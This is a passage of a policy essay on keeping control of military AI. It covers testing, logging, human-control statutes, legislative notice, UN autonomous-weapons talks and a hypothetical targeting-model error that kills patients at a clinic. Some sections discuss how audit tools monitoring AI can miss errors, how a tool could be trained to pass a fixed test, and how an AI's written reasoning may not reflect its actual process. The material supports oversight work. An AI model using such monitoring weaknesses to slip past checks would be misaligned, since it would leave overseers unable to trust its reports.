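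The remaining view is that neither should decide questions a legislature has left open. Unlike a contract limit, which is often secret and can be dropped in the next negotiation, a statute covers every supplier, is debated in public and survives a change of chief executive or defence secretary. If Congress decided whether agencies need a warrant to analyse purchased data, for example, it would matter much less whose model they used.

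Congress may take years to legislate, and somebody has to decide in the meantime. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the government can do anything the law doesn't forbid. If suppliers can set limits, they can rule out some of those uses. For domestic surveillance, the supplier's limit seems the safer temporary rule. The government can start later if Congress allows the practice, but profiles of a million people would be much harder to undo if Congress banned them. For weapons the choice is less clear, because soldiers may die for lack of a useful system before Congress votes.

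## Ways to adopt quickly and keep control

Armed forces want new software now, but legislatures may take years to set rules for it. In the meantime, a government can strengthen the checks on the software's use as it buys. Researchers and campaigners have proposed many ways to do this. Useful questions about each proposal are which failure it would fix, how it would work, how much it would reduce speed or capability, and whether anyone has tried something similar.

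### More testing where mistakes kill

A single testing rule for all software either makes clerks wait too long for a chatbot or lets a targeting program through too quickly. Steckler wants the amount of testing to depend on the system. A new fighter aircraft might need years of trials, while soldiers could test a cheap drone in the field. He would also spend more on test ranges and on red teams, which try to make a system fail.

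A ministry can also field an update in stages. Suppose 20 headquarters each handle 500 recommendations a week, and an update adds one error per 100 recommendations. If all 20 switch at once, the update causes 100 extra errors in the first week. If one headquarters switches first, the update causes five that week, and the other 19 get any improvements a week later. Software companies often release updates this way, but in an army it works only if someone checks afterwards what was at each target.

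Testing is expensive. Steckler cites a RAND estimate that it takes 21% of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15% for guided weapons. But skipping it has endangered troops. The United States rushed the M-16 rifle to Vietnam, where it often failed Marines in combat. Troops also may not use a new system even if they get it quickly. During the fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024, the captain of an American warship delayed installing an AI software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. Steckler blames a lack of doctrine and training, but a convincing test report might have helped too.

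### Human control in statute

Directive 3000.09 is only policy. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that no specific rules cover the military's use of general-purpose models, which might one day command battalions.

A statute could require a named person to be responsible for each attack, including those software recommends. It could also require that person to have some information from outside the system and be free to refuse. Test procedures could stay in regulations, which the department can revise as the technology changes.

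How much a rule requiring human control would weaken defences depends on its wording. A base could not defend itself against a hundred drones arriving at once if a person had to approve every shot, but it could if a person had to set only the area, the duration and the kinds of target. Congress has already written a narrow rule of this type in the fiscal 2026 authorisation act, which lets only federal employees or troops decide to fire missile interceptors.

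### Logs that investigators can use

After a mistaken strike, investigators may be unable to establish what the software recommended or who accepted its recommendation. Forethought wants agencies to log their use of AI comprehensively and treat the logs as federal records, which officials can't legally destroy at will. Government contracts often forbid suppliers to keep any data, so investigators can't count on getting the missing records from them.

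A useful log entry would include the model's version, the data it used, its recommendation, the approver's name and how long they spent on it. The ministry should also keep a working copy of every version so that investigators can rerun it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) goes further, proposing to register each AI agent to a legally responsible person and have software check its actions against legal rules as it acts. The design is mainly for businesses, and the paper lists defence use among its limits.

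Storing logs at a headquarters is cheap, but a jammed drone can't transmit its log and may destroy it on impact. A central record of targets would also attract spies. The closest precedent for these logs is the flight recorder, which airlines accept even though it sometimes shows that their crews were at fault.

Logs could also make it harder for commanders to claim ignorance. In the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Croatian officer, appeal judges at the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal held that a commander could be liable for subordinates' crimes only if relevant information had actually been available to him. A system that acts faster than anyone can watch may produce no such information before it does harm. A monthly report of its errors would give commanders that information, which is one reason some may not want to receive it.

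### More people and more suppliers

Forethought also suggests requiring several people to authorise the use of autonomous weapons, limiting how much autonomous force one person can command, and geofencing weapons so that they don't work outside set boundaries. These measures are meant to prevent a few people from using these weapons against their own country.

If one person may command at most 500 drones, an operation with 10,000 drones needs 20 commanders. If each independently has a 5% chance of refusing, at least one will refuse about 64% of the time. One refusal would ground only 500 drones, so the operation could still go ahead. The limit may help more by ensuring that 20 people know about the plan, any of whom could warn the legislature.

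Such limits could be fatal during a large attack if the defenders can't find enough commanders in time, so a government could apply them strictly at home and loosely at the front.

American nuclear forces have long had a two-person rule, under which nobody may handle or launch a nuclear weapon alone. But the president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement, and the crews mainly check that the order is authentic. Requiring a second person's approval is a weak check on a commander if that person verifies only that the order is genuine.

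Buying from several suppliers protects a ministry against a company that fails, raises its prices or withdraws. It also lets the ministry check one model against another. Suppose two models classify buildings as military or civilian, and each is wrong about 10% of them. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about 1% of the buildings. They will disagree about 18%, and a person can examine those. Models trained on the same images will share more mistakes, which reduces the benefit.

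The ministry would have to test and connect two products instead of one. It may also struggle to keep its suppliers independent. Steckler notes that large defence contractors have long blocked or absorbed competitors, and that newer firms such as Anduril and Shield AI have begun buying smaller ones. He would invest more in small specialist companies, including foreign ones. More competition would also weaken suppliers' power to refuse.

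### Help for overseers

Forethought makes three proposals that would help people outside the armed forces:

| Proposal | Failure it repairs | How it would work | Main cost | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff for legislatures | Members can't judge technical answers | Fellowships for engineers, and a revived Office of Technology Assessment | Salaries | The office advised Congress from the 1970s until 1995 |
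| Audit access to classified systems | Auditors depend on what officials tell them | More GAO staff able to audit AI in national security | Officials' time, and more people who could leak | GAO's October 2026 audit |
| Protected whistleblowing | Staff who see misuse can't safely report it | Allow them to take secrets to Congress | Some mistaken disclosures | A 1998 law gives intelligence staff a route through inspectors general |

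Audits and whistleblower complaints would hardly slow the armed forces, because no commander has to wait for them before acting. But an official who can block a complaint can defeat these checks. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld from Congress a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, although the inspector general had found it credible and urgent. Whistleblowers therefore need a way to reach legislators directly.

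### Notice within 72 hours

Legislators can't ask about an operation they have never heard of. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) proposes a deadline for telling them. The deadline would apply to offensive cyber systems that can attack without a person approving each engagement and might affect civilian infrastructure.

Within 72 hours of authorising such a deployment, the government would notify a legislative committee with access to classified information. The government would confirm that it had established who deployed and commanded the system, and that someone had assessed whether the expected harm was proportionate. It would also describe the targets and the foreseeable side effects, but could withhold the underlying evidence. The committee would later publish a redacted summary.

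An official could easily write an empty notice, so the committee could also hold closed sessions to question the technical staff who did the review. Malik and colleagues expect that staff would find it hard to keep a false account consistent under repeated questioning. They know of no direct test of this, and they acknowledge that legislators tend to avoid such laborious oversight.

They then compared oversight bodies in six democracies and found that at most one could lawfully receive the notice today. The exception is the US congressional intelligence committees, which could receive it only for covert action. Australia's committee has strong powers to demand secrets, but the law that created it bars it from examining particular operations. Britain's committee generally can't examine an ongoing operation, and the prime minister has a say in whether an operation is over.

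Canada's law offers a better model. A minister can block a review of an ongoing activity if the review would be harmful, but must give reasons and lift the block when the activity ends. Malik and colleagues would also require the government to notify the committee as soon as anyone authorises a deployment. Otherwise, the government could avoid this duty by never formally establishing who was in command.

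The notice would cause little delay, since nobody would have to wait for the committee's approval, but it might therefore arrive after the damage was done. American law already requires written notice within 48 hours of certain sensitive operations, such as those to kill or capture particular people. Malik and colleagues contrast this with quarterly briefings on military cyber operations, but another American statute also requires notice within 48 hours of sensitive cyber operations. The gap in American oversight is therefore smaller than they suggest, though the cyber notice is due after the operation rather than after its authorisation.

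As drafted, the proposal does not cover software that recommends targets to a person. A wider version could require notice whenever the armed forces start using such software in a campaign or for a new kind of target. Notice of every strike would be more than the committee could review.

### AI tools for overseers

More logs and notices are useful only if someone can read them. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that AI could help courts, legislators and the public follow civilian agencies' technical reasoning by explaining it in plain terms and identifying the assumptions that matter.

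He would require an agency to keep a dossier on each AI system it uses, covering its purpose, evaluations, monitoring and versions. A "material-model-change trigger" would specify which updates need a new legal process. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their AI to a set standard. One audit can cover many decisions, so oversight work could grow more slowly than the number of decisions.

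Armed forces could adopt the dossier and the trigger fairly easily. Deference from courts matters less, because courts rarely review military decisions. Caputo thinks current AI could support the basic system, but only with testing for each field, continued monitoring and legal safeguards.

Forethought proposes using software to search the logs and report suspicious behaviour to a court or committee. It considers AI systems easier to audit than people because they write out their reasoning and create records automatically. The records are an advantage, but the written reasoning is less reliable because it doesn't always reflect how the system reached its answer.

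Suppose a tool reviews 10,000 targeting recommendations a day, of which 100 contain serious errors. It catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, or 495. Auditors then have 585 cases to examine, about 15% of which contain serious errors. At ten minutes each, that takes roughly 98 hours a day, compared with almost 1,700 hours to examine all 10,000. Twelve or thirteen auditors working eight-hour days could do it.

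But the tool misses ten errors, and the auditors wouldn't know. A random sample of 200 unflagged cases would contain none of the ten about four times in five. The auditors would learn more by planting known errors in the logs and counting how many the tool found. A team that didn't build the tool should choose the errors, and change them often enough that nobody can train the tool to pass the test.

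Malik and colleagues had three copies of a language model read the oversight laws of the six democracies and fill in 36 answers. All three copies agreed on 30, but they exactly matched the researchers' own answers only 53% of the time, mostly because the researchers had been more generous. Either the model or the researchers could be right. Agreement between copies shows that a model is consistent, not that it is accurate, so a legislature shouldn't rely on a single model, especially one from the supplier it is investigating.

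### The UN talks

National safeguards bind only the countries that adopt them. States have discussed common rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In early September 2026 a group of experts agreed on elements of a possible agreement, but not on whether it would be binding. A campaigner told Reuters that states had diluted the text in the last hours of the talks (*States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*).

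In October, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

The treaty's members then met in Geneva from 16 November. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiating a set of rules, but the treaty works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. According to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. On 21 November, the members decided to spend two more years developing an agreement.

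Anews reports in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) that the experts may recommend making the planned agreement on autonomous weapons a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the conference's result a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said the conference had missed an opportunity. Both views are reasonable, because states agreed for the first time to draft an agreement on these weapons but haven't yet agreed to make it binding.

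Some observers want willing states to negotiate outside the Geneva talks. The campaign against landmines did this, and its treaty opened for signature in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and some European countries have recently withdrawn because of threats from Russia, as ThePrint noted in its coverage of the talks. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could still influence manufacturers and smaller armies, but it would leave out the states that worry each other most.

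Even a binding treaty would be hard to verify, since states are unlikely to let inspectors read their weapons' code. If they did, a drone's owner could still change its settings after an inspector had confirmed that it asks for a person's approval. Watching the weapon in combat may not help either. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that public information often doesn't establish how far people were involved in a particular attack. Captured drones might provide some evidence, as might logs if states agreed to show them to investigators, but there is little sign that they would. In November, procedural disputes prevented the conference from even reviewing how members were carrying out the existing convention.

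### Objections from both sides

Supporters of rapid adoption worry that safeguards will give rivals an advantage. Forethought accepts that some of its rules may slow adoption, and that protecting a democracy matters only if the democracy survives foreign competition. It therefore prefers safeguards that reduce capability only slightly. Logs, auditors and whistleblowers mostly meet that standard, but longer tests and extra approvals slow an army down, which matters most to a country under attack.

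But a country in that position may still support international rules. Ukraine was among the states that supported or were open to a new protocol, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. That doesn't mean Ukraine would give up any drones while Russia kept its own.

Campaigners object that safeguards can make an unacceptable weapon look respectable. A drone that targets people could pass its tests, keep perfect logs and have signed approval. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and it called for negotiations on new law in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people. It warns in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* that users will probably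 not know who or what the weapon will strike.

This is a good argument against relying on procedure alone. A commander cannot learn from a log, in advance, whether the person a drone will find is a soldier or a farmer. But a ban would still leave many systems that need testing and records, and the ICRC itself proposes restrictions on the autonomous weapons it would not prohibit. A government that claims its review is serious could publish how many weapons it has rejected. If it has rejected none after many reviews, the campaigners are probably right about it.

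### A targeting model updated every month

A ministry might buy a model that recommends vehicles and buildings to attack and is updated every month. The contract would give the ministry each version 12 days before public release, the right to keep working copies, and ownership of the logs. It would also require an open interface, so that another supplier's model could replace or check this one.

Testers spend 45 days on the first version and record its errors by season and type of target. Lawyers approve it for use outside towns. The ministry notifies a legislative committee of what the model will do and who is responsible for it.

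Each later version gets a five-day check and then a week at one headquarters. Early access lets the other headquarters switch on the day of public release instead of 12 days later. If the enemy learns to fool the current version, a commander can skip the week at one headquarters by signing an explanation that goes to the committee.

An update must go back for full review if the supplier replaces the underlying model, adds a new kind of target, or makes the system noticeably worse at recognising ambulances or clinics. The supplier describes the sixth version as a minor retraining. It identifies vehicles better but is too confident about buildings. The test collection contains few buildings whose use has changed, so the update passes, and an official signs a form classing it as minor.

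Three weeks later the model labels a former warehouse, which has been a clinic since spring, as an ammunition store. The approver looks at the label for 40 seconds and accepts it, and a missile kills patients and staff.

Investigators find the version, the images and the approver's name in the log. When they run the fifth version on the same images, it marks the building as uncertain, which would have sent the building to a second reviewer. The update therefore contributed to the mistake. They also find that headquarters had doubled each approver's workload. An analyst had warned about converted buildings and got no reply, and she can take her warning to the committee.

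The investigators question the approver as well as the official who classed the update as minor, the officer who set the workload and whoever ignored the analyst.

The ministry goes back to the fifth version the same day. Analysts search the logs and find 140 other buildings that the sixth version recommended, including 12 that nobody has attacked yet. They recheck those 12 first. A ministry without logs or old versions would have to stop using the model or keep using it without knowing what was wrong.

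If the mistake had come from an old database entry, both versions might have repeated it, and the comparison would have ruled out the update as the cause. The investigators would then need to know who maintained the entry and when anyone last checked it.

None of this would have saved the people in the clinic, but a rule requiring a source outside the model to confirm every building as a target might have saved them. Under that rule the army would attack fewer buildings each day, and some real ammunition stores would survive longer. The ministry could still allow 40-second approvals for vehicles in open country.
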